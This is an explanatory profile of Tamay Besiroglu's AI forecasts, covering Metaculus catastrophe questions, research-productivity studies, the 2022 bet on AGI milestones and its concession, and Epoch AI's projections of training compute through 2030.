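# Tamay Besiroglu's AI forecasts, from Metaculus to Epoch AI and Mechanize

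## Besiroglu's career and early work on forecasting and research productivity

Tamay Besiroglu researches the economics of machine learning and is the chief executive of Mechanize, a San Francisco company that builds training environments for AI models. Besiroglu earlier worked at the forecasting site Metaculus and co-founded the research institute Epoch AI. Besiroglu has made or co-written many forecasts about AI that include a date or a number, so readers can check some of them against events. Some are AI timelines, meaning forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Others concern the inputs to progress, mainly training compute (the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model) and research productivity (the rate of technical progress divided by the research effort that produces it).

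### From Metaculus to Mechanize

Besiroglu's earliest recorded work on forecasting is a series of questions about global catastrophes, written for Metaculus in October 2018. Metaculus collects probability forecasts from thousands of volunteers and scores them. The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin started it. *Mechanize*, a company profile on the jobs site Welcome to the Jungle, lists Besiroglu as a former Strategy and Operations Lead at Metaculus and a former research scientist at MIT.

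Besiroglu took an MPhil in Economics at Cambridge, wrote a 2020 dissertation on the productivity of machine learning research, and won the faculty's Stevenson prize. Besiroglu then worked in MIT's FutureTech group, where the work produced a 2022 paper on how AI might affect research. That same year, Besiroglu co-founded Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies what drives AI progress and projects trends in compute, data and algorithms. Besiroglu also made a public bet against short AI timelines in 2022, which was conceded in 2023.

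Mechanize launched in April 2025. In *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, Dyos (2025) reported for Fortune that two other Epoch researchers, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, were joining Besiroglu in the start-up, whose stated aim was "the full automation of the economy". The company sells something narrower, reinforcement learning environments for training AI models. These are simulated workplaces in which a model attempts a task, such as debugging a program or deploying an app, and receives a grade that serves as the reward signal. Besiroglu remained a research advisor to Epoch AI, according to the institute's author note on work by Erdil and Besiroglu.

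### Questions, resolution criteria and scores

Metaculus users answer questions about whether something will happen by a given date, when it will happen, or what value some quantity will take. They give a probability or, for dates and quantities, a probability distribution. The site then publishes a community prediction, which is the median of the users' forecasts with more weight on recent ones.

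Forecasting questions depend heavily on their resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether a prediction came true, which Metaculus compares to a legal contract. If two careful readers interpret a question differently, they are forecasting different things, and one will get a poor score through no fault of their own. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend asking whether a genuine clairvoyant could say definitively if the criteria were met, a check they credit to the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" has difficulty passing this check because nobody has settled how to tell such a goal from one the creators supplied. Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) have the same problem, since a date means little until someone specifies which tasks the system must perform. If the facts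 stay unclear, or events overturn an assumption behind a question, the site's administrators resolve it as ambiguous or annul it, and nobody gets a score.

For everything else, the score is based on the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that the site uses a logarithmic rule because it is "proper", which means that forecasters do best on average by reporting what they really believe. If forecasters were simply awarded the probability they gave to the outcome, someone who knows that a fair die shows a six one time in six would score higher, on average, by saying the chance is 5%.

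On yes-or-no questions, Metaculus's Baseline score is 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is the probability given to the true outcome. A forecast of 50% earns 0, and a correct forecast of 100% would earn 100. A forecast of 80% earns 68 points if the event happens and loses 132 if it does not, while a forecast of 90% earns 85 or loses 232. A person who thinks the chance is 80% should therefore expect 28 points from forecasting 80% and only 21 from forecasting 90%. Metaculus also computes a Peer score, the average gap between one forecaster's log score and everyone else's on the same question. Both scores average over the whole time a question is open, so a forecast that stands for a year counts for more than one entered the week before the deadline.

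Besiroglu's best-documented questions are the Ragnarök series of 2018, on global catastrophes. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* (Tamay, 2021), posted on the Effective Altruism Forum under a first name only, lists their subjects as nuclear war, biological risks, climate change and geoengineering, AI, and failures of nanotechnology. The series defines a catastrophe as an event that reduces the human population by at least 10% within five years. A near extinction does that and also reduces the population by at least 95% within 25 years. An interim summary, *Ragnarök series* (Besiroglu, 2019), appeared on Metaculus under Besiroglu's full name in October 2019. A further question on "other risks" opened in December 2021 (Tamay, 2021, *Ragnarök Question Series*).

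Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) divides the hard question of global catastrophe into conditional questions, including whether a catastrophe, if one occurs, will be due to a failure of AI. That question opened on 13 October 2018 and closes on 1 January 2100, and its entry lists a community forecast of 27%. In September 2023 Besiroglu calculated the probabilities that the community's answers then implied. The probability of an AI catastrophe had risen from 3.06% in June 2022 to 6.16%, and that of near extinction through AI from 1.56% to 3.39%. Over the same period, the probability of a biotechnological catastrophe fell from 2.21% to 1.52%. Dividing the probability of near extinction by that of catastrophe gives an implied better than even chance that an AI catastrophe would nearly wipe out humanity, compared with about 5% for a biotechnological catastrophe and 2% for nuclear war.

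Those probabilities are the Metaculus community's. Writing a question commits the writer to a definition but doesn't show which answer the writer would give. The community's record doesn't measure Besiroglu's own accuracy, and no personal Metaculus score for Besiroglu is public.

Forecasts about 2100 also cannot be scored until then. Metaculus faced a milder form of this problem in its *Forecasting AI Progress* tournament (2020), which mixed short-range questions with others that would resolve only after the organisers had paid out the prizes. Metaculus described these long-range questions as possibly the most important in the tournament. Entrants had to answer them to qualify for a prize, but their accuracy on them could not change their ranking, so a careless answer lost them no prize money. Long-range AI forecasts generally have the same problem.

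### Are better models getting harder to find?

Besiroglu's Cambridge dissertation examined whether each past improvement in machine learning had taken more research than the one before. Such work is modeled on the economics paper *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, which treats growth as the product of the effective number of researchers and their research productivity. Its best-known case is Moore's Law, the doubling of computer chip density every two years. Keeping up that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, and the industry has kept it up by hiring more of them.

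Besiroglu applied this reasoning to machine learning. The measure of progress was the top result over time on 93 benchmarks, which are standard tests with published scores, and the measure of research effort came from publications. Connecting the two is a knowledge production function:

dA/dt = δ · A^φ · L^λ

Here A is the stock of knowledge, in this case how good the best methods are, and dA/dt is the rate at which it grows. L is research effort. The constant δ sets the scale, and the argument depends on the two exponents.

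λ describes what happens when more people work at once. If λ were 1, twice the effort would bring twice the new knowledge. Below 1 there is a "standing on toes" effect, in which researchers duplicate one another's work or chase the same improvement. With λ at 0.5, to take a round number, doubling the effort raises output by only 41%.

φ describes how existing knowledge affects the search for more. Above 0 there is a "standing on shoulders" effect: old discoveries make new ones easier. It is tempting to infer that research productivity must then rise, but it need not. Productivity in the sense used here concerns proportional progress, so one divides dA/dt by A and by L, which gives δ · A^(φ−1) · L^(λ−1). As long as φ is below 1, that quantity shrinks as A grows. With φ at 0.5, a field that knows four times as much adds new knowledge twice as fast for the same effort, yet its growth rate has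 halved. The shoulders are real, but the next step up has become taller.

Besiroglu estimated that research productivity in machine learning had fallen by between 4% and 26%. Progress equals productivity times effort, so if these are annual rates, a 4% decline means effort must grow by a factor of 1/0.96, or about 4.2% a year, to hold progress steady. Effort would then double every 17 years. With a 26% decline, effort must grow by a factor of 1/0.74, or about 35% a year, and double every 2.3 years. Over a decade, effort would have to rise by about half in the first case and to roughly twenty times its starting level in the second. A field could sustain the slower growth almost indefinitely, but the faster growth would soon exhaust the supply of researchers unless something other than researchers could do the work. If anything, these figures understate the effort needed, because with λ below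 1 a faster influx of researchers itself lowers productivity.

For comparison with Besiroglu's range, the eighteenfold rise in research effort behind Moore's Law amounts to growth of 6% to 7% a year over some 45 years. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) studied long-run AI progress through benchmarks, patents and publications. They found roughly constant exponential growth over long periods, with patents and publications doubling every ten years. They treated publications as a measure of progress. If publications are instead treated as a measure of effort, as Besiroglu did, then steady progress while effort doubles each decade implies that productivity falls by nearly 7% a year. Both figures are towards the end of Besiroglu's range with slower declines, but neither tests the range because the periods and measures differ.

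The measures are the weak point of any such study. A paper is a crude unit of effort. Benchmark scores are awkward too, because they are capped at 100%. Moving from 98% to 99% correct adds only one percentage point but halves the errors, so the estimate of progress depends on which the researcher counts.

### What AI might do for research

Besiroglu's next study, *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022), addressed that last problem explicitly and added computing, an input that publication counts leave out. It examined how economic growth would change if scientists and engineers in every field used a great deal of computing per person, as deep learning researchers do.

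They gathered 151 computer vision models published between 2012 and 2021 that either classified images in the ImageNet collection or detected objects in the MS COCO collection, and estimated each model's compute. They measured progress as the gain over the baseline models used in the literature at the time, on a scale that reflects both the rise in accuracy and the fall in errors. On that scale, a move from 80% to 90% correct counts as twice as much progress as a move from 50% to 60%.

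They also needed a measure of the scientists' skill, so they trained a neural network on 49,251 machine learning papers to predict citations and journal quality from facts about the authors. The network had to compress those facts into a single number before making its predictions. This "human capital" score predicted the outcomes four to five times as well as the usual proxies, such as earlier citations.

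A regression on the pooled data then separated the contributions of compute and human capital. A 1% increase in compute was associated with a 0.15% to 0.18% higher rate of progress, and a 1% increase in human capital with a rate about 0.28% to 0.30% higher. In a competitive market, a laboratory would divide its research budget in proportion to these elasticities, with 29% to 44% going to computing, depending on the specification. By comparison, capital accounts for 3% to 20% of research spending in American science and engineering.

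The step from there to the whole economy runs through a growth model. New ideas depend on research capital K, scientists L and the existing stock of ideas A, with exponents β, γ and θ. In the long run the stock of ideas grows at the rate

g = n · (β + γ) / (1 − β − θ)

where n is population growth. Capital matters so much because it feeds on itself: better ideas raise output, some of the output becomes new equipment, and the equipment helps scientists to find more ideas. Besiroglu and colleagues took θ as 0.5 and γ as 0.4 from earlier literature. A capital share of 34%, the lower of their two pooled estimates, makes β about 0.21, and the fraction comes to 2.1. With population growth of 1% a year, a value that reproduces their published numbers, productivity grows by 2.1% a year. The higher pooled estimate gives 2.4%. American productivity grew by 1.2% a year on average from 1948 to 2021,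 and by 0.8% after 2000.

Because the denominator is small, modest changes in the assumptions affect the estimate considerably. Lowering θ from 0.5 to 0.4 reduces it from 2.1% to 1.6%. The choice of task matters more. Image classification alone implies 1.6% to 1.8%, and object detection, with only 40 observations, implies 3.1% to 3.9%. The regression may also attribute some of people's contribution to compute if well-funded laboratories employ engineers whose skill does not show up in citations. Besiroglu and colleagues argue that trade secrets at highly skilled laboratories would bias the result in the opposite direction.

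Besiroglu and colleagues' largest extrapolation is from two vision tasks to all of research. They defend it by arguing that the same architectures and scaling patterns recur across domains, and they expect industries to pay for data wherever the research is valuable enough. But Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) argue in *AI in Science* that the returns to AI tools differ between fields, because biology is rich in data while physics has few anomalies to learn from. They say the returns also differ between stages of research, with AI helping strongly in design and more subtly in generating questions. Applying a single capital share to every laboratory in the country leaves out these differences. The estimate of 2.1% to 2.4% is the growth rate that would follow if deep learning spread through research, and it does not cover when or whether that will happen.

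Besiroglu's 2020 and 2022 results are compatible, although the first seems to show research slowing down and the second seems to show it speeding up. If β is zero, which removes capital from research, the 2022 formula for long-run growth reduces to nγ/(1 − θ). The dissertation's function gives the same rate, with λ in place of γ and φ in place of θ. In both models, growth lasts only as long as the inputs to research keep growing. Even in the faster economy of the 2022 paper, the number of scientists rises by 1% a year while the growth rate stays constant, so research productivity per scientist keeps falling by about 1% a year. Capital growth, at about 3% a year in the same example, offsets this decline.

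Together, the papers also suggest that the dissertation may have understated the decline. It measured effort by publications while researchers were using more and more compute, and Besiroglu and colleagues cite a finding that compute accounts for 71% of the variation in performance on ImageNet. If the additional compute produced some of the progress, then progress per unit of combined labor and compute was falling faster than progress per publication.

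## The 2022 bet against short timelines, conceded in 2023

In early April 2022 Google announced PaLM, then an unusually large language model, and OpenAI announced the image generator DALL-E 2. A user of LessWrong, a forum with many readers who worry about AI risk, responded with *[RETRACTED] It’s time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022). The user estimated a more than 30% chance that AI systems would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years, and urged the leaders of effective altruism (EA), a movement that funds work on AI risk, to campaign among AI experts for limits on computing power. The post spread well beyond the forum, and Marginal Revolution's *When Can/Should We Pull the Plug?* (2022) quoted it the same month.

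Matthew Barnett and Besiroglu answered on 9 April with *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. They called the claim "strongly overstated" and worried that it would push EA leaders to act hastily. They listed seven milestones and offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one would occur. Takers could choose a deadline of 1 January 2026 at even odds, or 1 January 2030 at 3:1 in the pair's favor.

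Two people accepted. Tomás B. staked $500 against the pair's $500 on the 2026 deadline, and Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against their $500 on the 2030 deadline. The original poster withdrew the call for a fire alarm within a day or so but stood by the probability. The poster also offered to take the even-odds bet, despite thinking only two of the seven milestones were likely.

### What the odds implied

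At even odds, Barnett and Besiroglu stood to win or lose the same amount, so the 2026 bet was worth making if they thought they had a better than 50% chance of winning. For the 2030 bet, let p be the probability that at most one milestone occurs. They would win $1,500 with probability p and lose $500 otherwise, and these balance when

1,500p = 500(1 − p)

which gives p = 25%. Helm-Burger, on the other side, needed to be more than 75% sure that at least two milestones would occur.

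A bettor can therefore expect to lose the 2030 bet and still be right to make it. Barnett put the probability of losing it above 50%, while noting that he was not speaking for Besiroglu. A few months later, Google's Minerva model scored above 50% on MATH, one of the benchmarks in the bet. Barnett then revised the chances of winning to about 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030, the break-even values.

Several readers objected that the bet did not contradict the post it answered, and for the 2030 deadline the arithmetic supports them. Suppose someone accepts the 30% figure and is certain that two milestones would occur if the alarm proved justified. To reach 75% overall, that person must also think two milestones about 64% likely in the other 70% of cases. Someone who puts this at 50% reaches only 65% overall, and should prefer Barnett and Besiroglu's side of the bet to Helm-Burger's.

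Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI, meaning AI capable of fundamentally transforming the world, so anyone who gave AGI a 30% chance should give the milestones a much higher one. Barnett thought it would be baffling for AGI to be imminent while AI still could not drive well, wash dishes or solve mathematics word problems. The original poster answered that an AI could become extremely good at software engineering without getting much better at understanding the physical world. Barnett also pointed to the even-odds bet, because the post had predicted obvious big changes within three years.

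That last point is the stronger part of the reply. Takers of the 2026 bet had to believe only that two milestones were more likely than not. The bet tested a prediction of visible, rapid progress, but it could not test the 30% claim itself. Most of the three-to-seven-year window lay after the deadline, and an event correctly given a 30% chance still fails to happen 70% of the time.

The number of milestones also worked against Barnett and Besiroglu, who would lose if any two of the seven were met. If the milestones were equally likely and independent, a 23% chance for each would have brought the 2026 bet down to even odds. The corresponding figure for the 2030 bet is 34%. The milestones were not independent, since better models tend to improve on many tests at once. This helped the pair by making it more likely that no milestones would be met, but a few badly chosen thresholds could still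 lose them the bet.

Other readers explained why so few people with short timelines might accept. Money is worth less to someone who expects a catastrophe before the payout. Even someone certain of winning the 2030 bet would earn only 33% on the stake over nearly eight years, or about 3.8% a year. The economist Bryan Caplan and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had avoided the first problem in an earlier bet by having Caplan, the skeptic, pay up front. Without such an arrangement, the small number of takers was weak evidence that people did not believe in short timelines.

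### Which milestones AI met

Three of the seven milestones were scores on standard tests. MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, MATH has high-school competition problems, and APPS has programming problems. A fourth milestone was a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The other three concerned the cost of a training run, a household robot and Tesla's driving software.

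| Milestone | Met by 1 January 2026? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Over 90% on MATH, without a calculator or code execution | Yes, in September 2024 | OpenAI's o1 scored 94.8% |
| Gold medal at the IMO | Yes, in July 2025 | Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 of 42 points, enough for gold |
| Over 80% on every MMLU subject | Disputed | Average scores passed 80% in 2023, but faulty questions distort some subjects |
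| A training run of over 10^30 FLOP, or one costing $1bn at cloud prices | Unsettled | The terms require a credible estimate for a single run |
| Over 80% on APPS competition problems, with one attempt at each | Unsettled | The terms require a published score, and the test accepts some incorrect programs |
| A robot that loads and unloads a dishwasher at close to human speed | Not shown | The terms require measured speeds and an error rate below 1% |
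| Under one major Tesla self-driving mistake per 100,000 miles | Not shown | The terms require Tesla's own figures, including mistakes that a human driver prevented |

Two milestones were enough to lose both bets, because a milestone met by 2026 also counts for 2030. The two milestones that were clearly met are both in mathematics, and the evidence is weakest for the two that depend on machines acting in the physical world. The original post had described roughly this pattern as possible.

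The bet used terms from an earlier wager between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano, without the requirement that the model be open source. The Olympiad result would have surprised people with quite different views of AI. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* records that Christiano put the chance of a gold medal by the end of 2025 below 8%, while Yudkowsky, who is far more worried about sudden progress, put it above 16%.

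The MATH result is open to challenge because the bet excluded models that had trained on the test questions. One reader cited a study in which models did worse when researchers changed the problems, as evidence of contamination. Another replied that new numbers can make a problem harder for anyone, since exam writers choose numbers that work out neatly, and that the study had not checked how people did on the altered versions. The second reader also noted that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had done about as well on a new version of an easier mathematics test as on the original. The challenge weakens the MATH result somewhat but does not overturn it.

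The MMLU milestone looks like the easiest, but it is harder to settle because the terms required more than 80% on all 57 subjects. After GPT-4 averaged 86.4% in March 2023, readers began to tell Barnett that this condition had been met, and he asked whether OpenAI had published a score for each subject. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* reports that o1 beat the earlier GPT-4o on 54 of the 57, but that does not show that o1 passed 80% on all of them.

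A high score may also mean little in some subjects. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) found errors in 57% of the virology questions it examined, against an estimated 6.49% across the whole benchmark. If that share holds for the full virology test, a model that answered every sound question correctly would still need to match the answer key on about 65% of the flawed ones to reach 80%. This is possible because some flawed questions are merely unclear, but where the key is wrong, a model gains points by repeating the error.

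### The concessions

Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and Besiroglu conceded on 23 December 2023. Neither of the two clear milestones had yet occurred, so both men conceded based on how they expected the bet to turn out. Barnett said he expected any win to come from a technicality and didn't want to face years of people declaring victory early. One reader had already suggested that a British plan to spend £900m on a supercomputer would meet the $1bn condition, and Barnett explained that the condition applied to the cost of a single training run.

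Barnett conceded both bets and said explicitly that he was not asking Besiroglu to do the same. The notice of Besiroglu's concession nine months later is a single line that gives no reason and does not distinguish between the bets, so Barnett's reasons may not be Besiroglu's. One of the counterparties confirmed receiving payment from both men.

Barnett's own explanation came in a retrospective written before the concession, which called the bet a bad one even for someone with medium or long timelines. It went through the milestones individually:

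- **MMLU:** The trend pointed to scores above 90% within a few years, and random guessing already earns 25%. Barnett thought that 80% would not show much competence.
- **Training cost:** Compute was doubling every six months, and at that rate the pair would lose this condition "easily".
- **MATH:** Barnett estimated that about 80% of the problems were simple "plug-and-chug" exercises. The earlier record of 6.9% had also come from a version of GPT-2, a small and already outdated model.
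- **APPS:** DeepMind's work on its AlphaCode system had shown that incorrect programs could pass the tests. Barnett had missed this.
- **The Olympiad:** Christiano might have exaggerated how hard it is to win gold.
- **Dishes:** Barnett still thought the pair had been "fundamentally right".
- **Tesla:** Barnett had wanted a human-level standard, but most people drive well over 100,000 miles in a lifetime, so the threshold was lower than intended.

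A reader disputed the first item, which set an 80% threshold on MMLU. Typical people scored about 35% on the benchmark and experts about 90%, while GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, scored about 45%. Given those scores, the reader seems right that 80% was a demanding threshold in 2022, but Barnett seems right about the trend, which matters more for a bet with a deadline.

Barnett mostly blamed carelessness for the poor thresholds, having relied on other people's descriptions of MATH and downloaded the problems only after Minerva's result. The pair had mostly used benchmarks because Barnett considered them fairly neutral between people who expect AI to take off suddenly and people who expect a gradual rise. When defending the offer, Barnett had also said that AI would pass each of these benchmarks well before it reached AGI. On that view, losing the bet meant that AI had passed the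 tests sooner than expected, but did not mean that AGI was close.

Losing the bet shortened Barnett's timelines, though by less than some readers thought it should. Barnett's median date for AI that scores very highly on college exams moved from about 2030 to 2025. The median for AI that radically transforms the human condition moved from about 2070 to 2047, still much later because regulation, war and other obstacles could delay the effects of capable software. Besiroglu gave no revised timeline with the 2023 concession.

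### Did the trend in training costs predict a loss?

Barnett's remark about training costs is the only part of the retrospective that bears directly on Besiroglu's own research. Earlier in 2022, Besiroglu co-wrote a study estimating that training compute doubled about every six months for notable models in general and about every ten months for the largest, and the two rates lead to different forecasts.

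The deadline was 3.73 years after the offer. If the compute used in the largest run doubles every six months, it grows about 176-fold in that time. The rules of the bet allowed for computing prices to fall by 30% a year, which would reduce the price of each operation to 26% of its original level by January 2026. The cost of the largest run would therefore rise by a factor of 176 × 0.26, or about 46. If the largest run cost $22m in April 2022, the largest in January 2026 would cost about $1bn.

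With a doubling time of nine to ten months, compute would grow only about 26-fold and its cost would rise about sevenfold, so the starting run would have to cost about $145m.

PaLM's training run was among the largest of the time. Lennart Heim, an AI compute researcher and another co-author of the study, estimated in April 2022 that renting the hardware for it would cost between $9m and $23m. On the faster trend, its successor at the start of 2026 would cost between roughly $420m and $1.07bn. Only the top of that range reaches the threshold, so "easily" was too strong even at the rate Barnett used. On the slower trend, the range is about $60m to $160m.

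The condition concerned the largest run in the world, so the slower rate is the more natural one to apply. Besiroglu's published trend therefore did not predict that this milestone would be reached by 2026, though 2030 was less clear. By then the slower trend reaches $1bn from a starting cost between $12m and $25m, depending on whether the doubling time is nine months or ten, and PaLM's estimated cost falls largely within that range.

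The alternative threshold of 10^30 FLOP hardly mattered. PaLM used about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so a qualifying run would need about 400,000 times as much compute. Even if training compute doubled every six months, it would not reach that level until 2031.

### Settling a long bet early

In March 2022, shortly before this bet, Besiroglu proposed a way for people to bet on a distant question without waiting for the answer (Tamay 2022, *Tamay's Shortform*). Two people bet now and agree to report their current odds after a fixed period, such as five years. Each gives their odds to a trusted intermediary, who reveals both at once. Either person may then end the bet, and whoever the average of the two figures has moved towards receives a payment in proportion to the movement.

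Suppose two people each stake $500 at even odds. Five years later, one puts the probability of the event at 60% and the other at 90%. Their average of 75% is 25 percentage points above the original 50%, so on a simple reading of the rule, the person who bet on the event receives $250.

Both bettors have a reason to lie about their odds, so Besiroglu proposed requiring each of them to accept a sizable follow-up bet at the odds they had just reported. Michael St. Jules suggested that they should have to accept either side of that bet, so that overstating or understating their odds could cost them money, and Besiroglu agreed. The protection fails if someone can offset the follow-up bet elsewhere.

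St. Jules also found a problem that arises even when both bettors are honest. Suppose one privately believed 45% at the start and the other 90%, and they bet at 50%. Five years later neither has changed their mind, but their honest reports average 67.5%, so one pays the other $175. Besiroglu answered that whoever gets the better odds has the advantage in any bet, and that onlookers should pay most attention to large bets or to those between people whose judgment they trust. This is true of the bettors' expected profits, but an ordinary bet is eventually settled by what happened. Besiroglu's procedure can settle a bet on opinion alone, so a payment need not show which side the evidence favors.

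Another user, Dagon, doubted that two people who each think the other irrational would come closer to agreeing on a question that events cannot yet test. Dagon preferred to look for short-term outcomes that the two would predict differently. That is a better method when such outcomes exist, but Besiroglu had designed the procedure for people who could not find any.

Barnett and Besiroglu included the procedure in their offer as an option, with a series of two-year contracts. The first contract would have been due to settle in April 2024, but they had both conceded outright by then.

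### Later bets on AI

Besiroglu later made another bet, this time with Mike Knoop, who runs a prize with the AI researcher François Chollet for solving the ARC-AGI reasoning puzzles. The bet was about deep learning versus program synthesis, the automatic search for a program that produces the required outputs. *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (Knoop and Chollet, 2024) argued that deep learning alone would not be enough to win the prize. Traders on the prediction market Manifold gave Besiroglu an 87% chance of winning, according to an undated listing on the page for *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*. The outcome could depend heavily on how the terms treat a system that combines the two methods, as Knoop and Chollet recommended.

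Besiroglu's bet with the mathematician Daniel Litt has clearer terms, and this time he is betting on rapid progress. In *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025), he bet that by March 2030 the best AI models could write number theory papers as good as those the *Annals of Mathematics* published in 2025. The models must work without detailed mathematical guidance and use at most $100,000 of computing per paper. Litt is the judge and intends to favor Besiroglu if the result is unclear.

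The bet normally requires a repeatable ability, but Litt said traders should expect Besiroglu to win if an AI autonomously proved something like the Riemann hypothesis before 2030.

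## Epoch AI's projections of compute, data and algorithmic progress

The 2022 bet had a deadline and money at stake. The studies that Besiroglu co-wrote at Epoch AI are harder to score, because most of them either describe the past or estimate what would be possible under stated conditions. A measured growth rate may be inaccurate, but it isn't a prediction about next year. An estimate of the largest training run that companies could carry out by 2030, if they chose to pay for it, is a conditional projection, and it isn't refuted if they choose not to. Only a forecast, a claim that something will happen by some date, can turn out right or wrong. Descriptions are easily confused with forecasts because extending a line on a chart turns one into the other.

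### One trend in training compute or two?

In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) estimated the training compute of 123 milestone systems going back to the 1950s. Training compute doubled about every 20 months until 2010, close to the pace of Moore's Law, and about every six months after that. Starting in late 2015 with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, large corporations released a series of models that needed 10 to 100 times as much compute as their contemporaries, and the group treated these as a separate trend. They estimated that compute doubled every 5.7 months for ordinary models (interval 4.3 to 9.0) and every 9.9 months for the largest (interval 7.7 to 17.1). Over five years, the faster rate multiplies compute almost 1,500-fold and the slower one 67-fold.

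Sevilla and colleagues acknowledged that they picked out the large models by intuition and justified the choice afterwards with a Z-value threshold. The threshold required a model's compute to lie a certain number of standard deviations above that of models published around the same time. They wrote that there was "room for alternative interpretations of the data" and that they were not confident in the distinction.

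They had good reasons for doubt. The slower trend rested on 16 models, and the two intervals overlap. Pooling every model from 2016 onwards gives a doubling time of 6.7 months. When the group looked only at record-setting models, compute grew as fast after September 2015 as before it. The slower trend also starts with the early Go programs, which were outliers for their time and so make the growth that followed look flat for a while. In 2020 GPT-3 needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017.

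Later data favor the faster rate. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold a year. This sample leaves out game-playing programs and starts later, but the slowdown does seem to have been noise, as the 2022 paper suggested it might be.

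The largest known training runs fit the 2022 growth rates slightly less neatly. Google's PaLM used about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP in April 2022. Growth from there to mid-2026 would give about 9 × 10^25 FLOP at the slower 2022 rate and about 1.2 × 10^27 at the faster one. The largest run that Epoch AI knew of by then was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, which is nearer the faster projection on a log scale. But xAI's previous model, Grok 3, had already used an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 in February 2025. The known record therefore barely rose for more than a year, although some developers may have made larger runs without disclosing them.

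### How large a run is possible by 2030?

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, which Besiroglu co-wrote in August 2024, examined whether training compute could physically keep growing about fourfold a year to the end of the decade. The team concluded that training runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by then. Such a run would use roughly 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4, an increase similar to that from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

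Epoch AI estimated the supply of four inputs in 2030, allowing for competition over power and chips, and calculated how large a training run each input would support over two to nine months.

| Constraint | Supply by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power, one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power, several US sites linked together | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
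| Chips | 20 to 400 million equivalents of Nvidia's H100 | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (word fragments) | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | Not a stock, but a limit on speed | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Latency is the minimum time each training step takes, no matter how many chips are available. Larger models need more sequential steps. Developers can reduce the number of steps by processing more data in each one, but beyond a certain batch size the extra data helps less and less, so eventually models become too large to train in the time available.

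Epoch AI expected power to be the first constraint on the size of training runs. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, trained with about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, had needed 27 megawatts, and a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be 5,000 times as large. The team expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to halve the energy needed, and training to last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power required by a factor of 24, so the larger run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts. That is slightly more than the largest campus then under discussion would use, but less than the 8 gigawatts the team thought the best-resourced company could obtain across several sites.

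So far the hardware is ahead of schedule. If training compute grows fourfold a year to reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP in late 2030, it should be at about 8 × 10^26 in late 2026. By Epoch AI's count, the largest known data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. Running at 40% of their 16-bit peak for 100 days, that many chips could complete a run of about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, more than six times what the trend requires. That margin may shrink. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, but Meta's planned Hyperion site, at 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028, implies a doubling time closer to eleven months. At that slower pace, a 100-day run at the largest site would reach about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030, and reaching 2 × 10^29 would require longer training or 8-bit arithmetic.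 Epoch AI later found that longer runs had contributed about a third of the growth in compute since 2018, and warned that they could stop contributing around 2027.

It doesn't follow that anyone will train such a model. The 2024 team estimated that it would require hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, and largely didn't analyze whether anyone would choose to invest that much.

### Frontier models below 10^26 FLOP

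Whether developers will decide to train much larger models now looks less certain than whether the hardware will be available. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's pretraining losses, which measure how well a model predicts text before any later training. The article also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). At about the same time, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote that people often overestimate the compute used for the company's models, according to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

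A run of 10^26 FLOP is about an eighth of what the 2030 projection implies for late 2026. The word "most" allows for exceptions, though. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) relayed a clarification that the figure includes the later stage of reinforcement learning. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov lowered his earlier guess of 3 × 10^26 for the Claude Opus 4 series, but thought that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still exceed 10^26.

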